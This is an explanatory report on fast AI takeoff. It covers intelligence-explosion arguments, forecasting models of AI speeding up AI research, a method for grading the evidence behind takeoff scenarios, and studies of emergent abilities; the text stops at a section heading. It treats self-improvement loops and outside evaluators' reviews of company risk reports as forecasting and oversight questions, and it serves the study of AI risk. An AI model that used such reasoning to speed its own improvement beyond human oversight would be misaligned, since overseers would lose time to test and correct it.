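# Fast-takeoff mechanisms and the machine learning evidence for them

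## What a fast AI takeoff is and what it is said to depend on

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. A fast takeoff is one that lasts months or less. Nobody has observed a takeoff, and researchers disagree about whether one would take decades, years or weeks. The length is a separate question from the starting date, so a forecaster who doesn't expect human-level AI until 2060 can still expect a takeoff of six weeks. Governments and AI companies care about the length mainly because it determines how much time they would have to notice what is happening, test the new systems and correct mistakes.

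The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in a 1965 article imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He therefore concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

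Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast this as a chain of premises that a critic can deny one at a time. The premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that soon after there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last step, provided that intelligence is comparable across systems and nothing gets in the way, whether a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

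None of this determines how fast a takeoff would be. Chalmers stipulated that each "soon after" means "within decades", though he thought "within years" would be reasonable for the last one. A separate argument, the speed explosion, does give a timetable, but Chalmers treated it as logically independent of Good's argument and did not base his own timeframes on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and AI systems become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. Progress would still accelerate, though, wherever one round of improvement shortens the next.

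Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put takeoff on the clock. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out, Bostrom counted from human-level AI to radical superintelligence: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, minutes to days for a fast one. (A takeoff of three months is therefore moderate in his terms and fast in the sense above.) He reasoned from a simple equation:

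rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise again after "crossover", the point past which the system drives most of its own improvement. He thought recalcitrance might well fall, since a project could buy more hardware or let its AI read the whole internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

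The guide's author was not persuaded, and used Google to show how far off crossover can be. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their hours searching the web, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A commenter on the guide also objected that spare hardware and unread text would greatly help only an AI that had reached human level without using either. This objection has held up well for text, at least, since developers train language models on much of the internet from the start.

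Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be gradual, measured it by the growth of the world economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is still extremely rapid by historical standards. He expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually has a good part of the effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, explain that this implies AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. Christiano held his view with moderate confidence and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

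His measure has a known flaw. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while it remained a small part of the economy, then come to dominate output quite abruptly. Output would then show a fast takeoff even though the technology had made no leap. Output can also fail to reflect rapid progress if a company deploys little of what it develops in its laboratory.

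### How developers build and measure AI systems

Later estimates of takeoff speed depend on some basic facts about machine learning. A neural network uses fixed rules to combine an input with a very large set of numbers, called weights, and produce an output. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Inference means running the trained network to produce outputs.

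Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation in its account of a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. Suppose a company trains a human-level AI over four months with 10^32 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^16 operations a second. A tenth of the computing power used for training could run 100 million copies, each doing as much research in a day as a person. The inputs are guesses, but if the result were a thousand times too high, the company would still have the equivalent of 100,000 researchers.

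Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers add computation ("compute") and data. The relationship is a power law, so each doubling of an input reduces loss by the same fraction. If loss falls with compute to the power −0.05, for example, a doubling cuts it by about 3.4% and a tenfold increase by about 11%. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude. Much of the argument about sudden abilities arises because nobody has a comparable rule for predicting the loss at which a model will first be able to debug a large program or design an experiment.

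Developers also find better algorithms, which get the same result from less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from these algorithms. A new method that needs a tenth of the operations raises effective compute tenfold on the same chips. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the recent doubling time of effective training compute at about three months, or about sixteenfold growth a year.

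A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and it stops measuring progress once scores get close to the maximum. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the level of human experts. Two newer measures are better suited to tracking progress over years. One is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human professional needs. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

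The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its statistical model gives every AI system a capability value and every benchmark a difficulty value, choosing the values that best fit all the results. This makes it possible to compare systems that were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Neither METR's measure nor the ECI directly shows how close a system is to doing a scientist's job, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and a point on the ECI has no natural meaning outside the index.

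### Speed without a jump

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom did. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find automating the task profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. He chose 20% because a few one-off successes, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, and AI might already have transformed the world by the time it could automate 50%.

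He divided a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that the fully capable AI needs. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, though he considered anything from one to eight factors plausible. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the sum of the growth rates of software, computation per dollar and spending. He estimated that without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half a factor of ten a year, so covering the distance would take eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully, with more bottlenecks, raised the estimate to twelve years. Letting partly automated research feed back into progress reduced it to five. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, the median was about three years.

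The drop from twelve years to five comes from a feedback loop in a formal model whose inputs are mostly educated guesses. Of those inputs, at least the growth rates now look too low. Sixteenfold growth a year is about 1.2 factors of ten, so a gap of four factors of ten would close in a little over three years, even without help from AI, if that pace holds. It may not, because some of the growth comes from spending, which cannot multiply forever.

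Davidson's measure of takeoff time ends at human-level AI, where a takeoff in the strict sense begins. His best guess was that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year. He argued that human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and that software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year. He also noted that this period had not been his main focus.

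AI Futures Project's newer *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers more of that range. It starts from an "automated coder", a system able to replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff, and ends at AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that it takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The group says that only some of the parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

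Davidson's results show that a takeoff can be quick without any jump. He assumed that AI capabilities improve continuously with research effort, which rules out sudden breakthroughs, but a tenth of his simulations still went from 20% to 100% in 0.8 years or less. In those runs the gap tended to be small, and companies could cross much of it just by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. In some of them, AI was also doing a good deal of AI research by the time it reached 20%. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

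A discontinuity, by contrast, is a jump well above the earlier trend. Katja Grace, whose definition is listed in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. If an index had been rising by 15 points a year and a new model landed 60 points above the trend line, that would be a four-year discontinuity. Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend on which past trend the forecaster extrapolates. For example, a forecaster who extrapolated the eighteenth century's rate of technological progress would have seen the nineteenth century as a discontinuity.

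A takeoff with a discontinuity can still be slow, since years of slow work may follow the leap. A continuous takeoff can also be fast. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff driven by sheer scale can leave little or no time between the first transformatively useful AI and AI that is far superhuman. Abilities that broke from their trend would be evidence that a discontinuity is likely. Showing that a continuous takeoff would be fast instead requires measuring growth rates and checking whether they are rising.

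### Five mechanisms and what each one does in a scenario

Fast-takeoff scenarios draw on various combinations of five phenomena from machine learning. One is emergent abilities, which would produce a sudden jump in capability. These are abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that the smaller models' scores did not predict. For example, a company might train a larger model expecting a modest gain and find that it can run a research project alone.

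Grokking is a neural network's late and abrupt change from memorising its training data to generalising, which means handling examples outside that data. The network's score on the training data is already close to perfect by then, so developers who watch only that score get no warning of the change.

In-context learning means doing a new task from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. In fast-takeoff scenarios, a deployed system could use it to learn an unfamiliar field within hours by reading about it, whereas retraining would take months.

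Compute overhang is available computing power that a new algorithm or model could use immediately, so AI could expand without waiting for new chips to be made. The chips that trained a system can start running huge numbers of copies of it as soon as training ends. A more efficient algorithm would also make every existing chip more useful.

In the remaining mechanism, the self-improvement loop, growth compounds because AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help more. Forethought distinguishes loops in which AI improves software, chip design or the number of chips. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. A takeoff that lasts months would therefore have to come almost entirely from the software loop. If each cycle of that loop required a new three-month training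 run, there would be four cycles a year. Developers can shorten the cycle by fine-tuning an existing model, which means briefly training it further, and AI might speed up training itself.

Each mechanism needs its own evidence, because a scenario can fail at one step even when the evidence for its other steps is good. In what Astral Codex Ten calls the skeptics' world, the first few thousand of the 100 million copies do all the work that can be done without a long training run or a new chip factory, and the rest sit idle until one is finished. The overhang in that world is enormous, but research goes only a little faster. Other scenarios need neither an overhang of that size nor a jump. AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, gets most of its speed from AI systems that automate AI research, so proof that abilities never emerge suddenly would hardly weaken it. Strong evidence that experiments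 and training runs hold research back, however many AI researchers are available, would weaken it seriously.

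## How to break a takeoff scenario into claims and grade the evidence

Most fast-takeoff scenarios are stories, and readers can easily miss a weak step in a story. For example, no experiment could count for or against a sentence like "Once AI took over the lab's research, progress exploded," because it leaves out how much faster progress became and how long the change lasted. The first step in checking a scenario is therefore to rewrite it as claims specific enough to test.

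### From a sentence to a grade

Each step should become a claim with a cause, an effect, a size and a duration. The sentence above might become "After AI systems take over all of a company's research (cause), its software improves (effect) ten times as fast as before (size) for at least a year (duration)." The size and duration determine what the evidence must support. A tenfold speed-up produces ten years of progress at the old rate if it lasts a year, but only ten months of progress if it lasts a month. Scenarios rarely state these numbers, though their dates often imply them.

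The next step is to name the machine learning result that the claim depends on. Here it is the historical relationship between the amount of research in a field of AI and the rate at which the field's software improved. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use estimates of this relationship from three fields. Other claims in a scenario may rest on an analogy instead of a machine learning result.

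The next step is to answer two questions separately. The first, the existence question, is whether anyone has observed the phenomenon at all. For example, AI does seem to speed up AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

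The sufficiency question is whether the phenomenon is large, general and fast enough to have the effect the scenario requires. Evidence of a twofold speed-up doesn't establish a tenfold one. Well-specified tasks with easily graded results are only part of research, and a year of faster progress doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. The only support for a tenfold speed-up is a calculation by Chan and colleagues that fully automated research would reach it in about a year and a half if nothing else held it back.

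The claim then gets one of four grades, according to the best evidence for it.

| Grade | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shown at scale | Observations of frontier systems or of the companies that build them | AI writes most of the code at a leading AI company |
| Shown in small systems | Experiments with small networks or simplified tasks | A small network switches abruptly from memorising to generalising |
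| Modelled | A formal model with estimated inputs | Fully automated research becomes ten times as fast within two years |
| Speculative | None of these; often an analogy or an intuition | AI crosses a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans |

The example splits into two claims. "AI speeds up AI research" gets the top grade, while "AI will speed it up tenfold" gets only "modelled". Grading them separately prevents good evidence for a modest effect from raising the grade of a claim about a much larger one.

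A grade describes the kind of evidence behind a claim, so a claim with a low grade may still be true. In January 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted, and the claim that AI would soon write most of that code was a projection. By May 2026, the share was over 80%, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

The last step is to say what observation would change the grade. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is a useful example. It covers eleven arguments for expecting a discontinuity around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas), and for most of them it lists findings that would make the argument convincing. For the intelligence explosion, one such finding would be a quantitative model, built on current relationships, that implied very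 fast growth. Chan and colleagues offer such a model, so by that test the argument is now stronger.

Directly measuring a tenfold speed-up inside a company with fully automated research would raise the claim's grade to "shown at scale". Evidence that research experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow could undermine the claim. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not produce an explosion in that case. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments need compute to grow in this way.

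A scenario can be unlikely even if most of its steps have good grades. If it needs five steps in a row, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. A step matters less if the scenario could reach the same point by another route.

### A short argument taken apart

A quickly written post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about takeoff, is good to practise on because its author numbered the premises. One premise is that the ability to generalise is "lumpy", meaning that sometimes a large input brings little progress and sometimes a small input brings a lot. Another is that takeoff will happen once machines can generalise well enough. The conclusion is that there is a high chance some small input will carry AI over the threshold.

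As evidence of lumpiness, the author cites the paper that introduced grokking. A commenter objected that grokking isn't very sudden and only looks that way because the paper's graphs use a logarithmic axis, which compresses the later part of training. Even if grokking is sudden, a network that groks an arithmetic task has become good at that task, while the post's scenario requires a gain across many fields at once in a vastly larger system. I would grade grokking itself as "shown in small systems" and its role in a takeoff as speculative. That role would be less speculative if a frontier model abruptly improved on many unrelated tasks partway through training.

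The author also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, as evidence of lumpiness, but admits to having trouble saying exactly why. The point is presumably that progress in a single domain can be abrupt, but even establishing that would require comparing the program with the earlier trend in computer Go. A leap on a measure also means little if nobody had previously tried to improve that measure. AI Impacts raised this problem with AlphaZero, a related program that some people saw as a leap in the ability to play many games with one system. Strength at Go, where every game ends with a clear result, doesn't carry over to designing AI systems.

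The comparison between chimpanzees and humans matters most, because the author uses it as evidence for two premises. Human brains are only three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans are good at a vast range of things chimpanzees can't do, which suggests that a modest change in mental architecture can improve ability in every domain. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, also took over the world, which suggests a threshold.

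The difference in outcome is undisputed, but its cause is unclear. AI Impacts points out that evolution wasn't selecting for the activities humans excel at. If it had been, some animals with chimp-sized brains might well have been only somewhat worse at them. Language and the sharing of inventions may also explain more of human success than individual intelligence does. The commenter who objected to the grokking example made a related point, which probably convinced the post's author. An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Human culture partly fixed this, which allowed a sudden gain. AI developers waste far less of what their systems learn, so no such gain is available to them.

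The wider argument about chimpanzees is still open. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises an influential reply by Paul Christiano, but its author calls the arguments quite speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The comparison is speculative evidence about AI. It would help to know how sharply an AI system's ability rises after a modest change to its size or design, which developers can measure directly.

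The post also leaves out most of the numbers that a claim needs: how small the decisive input would be, where the threshold lies, and how long the takeoff would last once AI had crossed it. If every premise were true, they would make a good case for a discontinuity, but the takeoff that followed could still last decades.

### What should count as evidence

Two papers look at much the same question and reach very different conclusions, largely because they disagree about what counts as evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of recent predictions of catastrophe, El Louadi (2025) finds "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's article. He writes that no system has improved itself in a sustained, open-ended and autonomous way. Experimental attempts at this made modest gains for a round or two and then levelled off, he says, and human researchers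 devised every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025. He concludes that superintelligence is unlikely to cause a catastrophe soon, and that governments should worry about job losses and the concentration of power instead.

Chan and colleagues agree that no intelligence explosion has happened. They ask what might stop one and assess the evidence for each obstacle separately. They think the evidence on diminishing returns, where each advance takes more work than the last, favours an explosion, though it rests on limited data and simplified models. They find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back, and think a shortage of data would matter more in some fields than in others. There is only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence about how much slow processes such as training runs would limit progress.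 They conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one.

El Louadi's standard has several advantages. Positive feedback loops are common, but AI Impacts notes that they very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. A forecaster who believed in every loop with a plausible mechanism would predict many explosions that never happen. Requiring direct observation of the predicted effect filters out these errors and leaves the forecaster little room to adjust the test to suit the answer. It also avoids false alarms, which draw attention and money away from harms that are already happening.

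How much an absence proves, though, depends on what the theory predicted. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × P(no explosion so far, if the theory is true) / P(no explosion so far, if it is false)

The bottom probability, the chance of seeing no explosion if the theory is false, is close to 1. A theory that gave an even chance of an explosion by 2025 would therefore have its odds halved when none occurred. A theory in which a loop can run away only once AI does nearly all AI research might have given a 2% chance by 2025, and its odds would fall by just 2%. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in 2023 could complete only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, so for nearly all of the sixty years no AI system could have started the process. The attempts at self-improvement that levelled off are better evidence than the sixty years without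 an explosion, because in those cases somebody tried to start a loop.

El Louadi's evidence is also weaker than his certainty suggests. His main graph contrasts the steep curves of a fast takeoff with a smooth line labelled as the observed path of AI's loss. He produced that line by applying a scaling law to the growth in training compute, so it would be smooth whatever had happened in the laboratories. He also supports his conclusion by quoting a review by "McKenzie et al." that is not in his reference list.

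The best argument for the standard that Chan and colleagues use is timing. If an intelligence explosion squeezes years of progress into months, most of the time to respond will be gone before anyone has proof that one is under way, but its components can be measured earlier. Their approach also shows what to find out next, such as how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

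Its weakness is that many incompatible futures are consistent with the evidence. For example, the estimates of diminishing returns are above 1 if fully automated research would accelerate and below 1 if it would fade. The central estimates for all three fields are above 1, but in two of the fields the plausible range extends well below it. Several of the paper's more than twenty authors also work for OpenAI or Anthropic. This doesn't make them wrong, but these companies hold much of the missing data.

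Separating belief in a scenario from preparation for it resolves part of the disagreement. A small chance of enormous harm can justify preparing for it, but the size of the harm doesn't make it more likely. El Louadi is right that nobody can give a completed intelligence explosion the top grade, but the evidence for some of its components already merits more than the bottom grade.

### Common errors

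**Treating existence as sufficiency.** After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". The doubling answers the existence question for a self-improvement loop, but whether it compounds is the sufficiency question. Readers who remember the forecast but forget its condition skip that second question. Cotra explains that compounding isn't automatic because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That would be important evidence of sufficiency, but Anthropic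 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

**A lack of acceleration so far does not disprove later acceleration.** El Louadi found no sign of acceleration in data ending in the third quarter of 2025. He called his verdict "unambiguous", though he conceded that acceleration might come later. METR then found that from October 2025 onwards Anthropic's scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. That is far short of an intelligence explosion, but it is the sort of change he said was missing. An apparent absence may also depend on which models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that the models Anthropic has released could be read as showing a single step up, followed by progress at the old rate. That reading fails once the unreleased models are included.

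Relying on one metric can be misleading when scores are close to its maximum. El Louadi argues that research has diminishing returns because annual spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best scores had passed 86% by 2024, which left fewer than 14 points to gain, so another 16-point gain was impossible however well the research was going.

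Metrics can mislead in the other direction too. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time of the time horizon at about three and a half months, half the original estimate, but warns that this could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, which all involve coding, an area AI companies concentrate on. Even a composite index depends on how it is built. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's figure of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

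Controlled trials can also leave out important cases. In a follow-up trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, METR (2026) found that the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most tended to be missing from the data, so the measured effect was probably too low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so such problems are likely to grow. A claim is much safer when several measures with different weaknesses support it.

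It is a mistake to take a company's self-report at face value. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the company's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. A poor self-report can still reach the right answer, so it is sensible to look for a second source.

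The wording of a report can matter as much as the data. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than doubled it. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

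Self-reports can also sound more dramatic than they should. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. This is an estimate of labour uplift, or how many times faster people work with AI than without it. It doesn't mean that the company's models are improving twelve times faster. Cotra estimates that labour uplift would have to be somewhere around ten for overall progress to double. Outside assessors can clear up such confusions, but they depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can examine the benchmark results but have to trust METR's judgement on much of the rest.

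## Emergent abilities: do capabilities jump with scale?

In the simplest sudden takeoff scenario, a company trains its next model the same way as the last one but with several times the compute, and the new model turns out to have a dangerous, general ability that no earlier model had.

A jump in capabilities with scale could cause a fast takeoff only if researchers could not predict it from smaller models' scores and the new ability covered many kinds of task at once. Researchers have argued about predictability since 2022 but have given much less attention to breadth, which matters at least as much.

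### The first examples

An early example came from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, describes a significant jump in arithmetic ability between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion weights. The larger version was reliable at two-digit arithmetic and usually right on three-digit problems, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for arithmetic.

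Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of similar cases. The definition of an emergent ability given earlier comes from their paper. On a graph, scores stay close to random guessing as training compute grows, then climb well above it past some threshold. The threshold varied enormously between abilities:

| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) |
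|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working | LaMDA | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems with step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

A model's failure on a test can be misleading about what needs to change, as happened with the word-meaning test. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected the network's design or training objective, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and far more compute.

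Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could change, and expected better training data, for example, to lower them. They also suspected that part of the effect came from how researchers score answers. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of parts right.

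### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a theory with testable predictions. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, a correct answer is L tokens long, and the grader gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, then:

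chance of a correct answer ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by about a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the score rises more than eightfold. Weaker models seem to have no ability. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher who saw that zero and then a score of 60% from a much larger model could easily conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

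Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one. With this scoring, performance improved smoothly with scale instead of jumping. They then returned to all-or-nothing scoring with many more test questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

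They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the published examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only when the output exactly matches the correct text, and the other only when the model rates the correct option as the most probable. The researchers then tested LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were public. Its jumps disappeared when they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. They also created jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. Under that rule, networks that were improving smoothly seemed to gain the skill abruptly.

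The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula still matched the shape of the GPT-3 results. It is less clear how far the result extends. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some claimed emergent abilities are probably mirages, and they explicitly leave open that language models can have real ones.

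### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a kind of jump that better scoring did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared scores on 12 datasets with each model's training loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

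On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and maths word problems in the two languages, every model performed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Brier scores did improve before the threshold, but only towards the value that a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The LaMDA result therefore calls for some caution, since a smoothly improving Brier score can mean that a model is becoming less confident in its wrong answers without getting better at the task.

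In the curves that Du and colleagues found, however, scores began to climb gradually at the threshold rather than jumping. A developer who tested models often enough would see the climb begin. The danger is greater for a developer who trains a model with ten times the compute of the last one without testing any in between.

Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training 200 times at each network size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while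 the share of successful runs rose gradually. The two groups were still distinct on a continuous measure of error.

Researchers found a similar split in a real language model, the version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They scrambled its final layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored close to zero because they never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while others reached 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format every time. The experiment mostly tested whether models learned the answer format, so it provides little evidence about how they acquire deeper abilities.

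A company usually trains a frontier model once, so it sees only one of the outcomes that training could have produced. Suppose the chance that a training run produces some skill rises from 20% in one generation to 60% in the next. The most likely outcome, at 48%, is that the older model lacks the skill and the newer one has it. This would look like a jump even though the underlying chance rose only moderately. Whether frontier training runs vary in this way is unknown, because repeating one many times would cost too much.

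Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, identified what changes inside a model when it gains a skill. They studied Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies from throughout training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this jump varied randomly between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models, and in some small models it never happened.

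The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that controls how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers imposed the attention patterns from just after the jump on the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. They needed patterns from several attention units, called heads, because one head might find the previous token while another copied the right number. Networks trained on artificial tasks also learned smoothly and almost at once when the researchers supplied the correct attention pattern from the start.

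These experiments show that some narrow skills do appear abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. Sudden changes also occur within a single training run, as in grokking. Under the grades used in this report, abrupt rises in benchmark scores are shown at scale, since GPT-3 and PaLM were frontier models when researchers tested them. Abrupt changes under continuous measures are shown in small systems. No experiment has shown anything close to a sudden gain across many unrelated abilities, so that claim is speculative.

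*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines emergence only for a stated sequence of models and a stated measurement. This is a useful standard for claims about emergence. A forecast that "general intelligence will emerge at the next scale" does not meet it, because it specifies neither the models nor the measurement.

### How much warning developers could get

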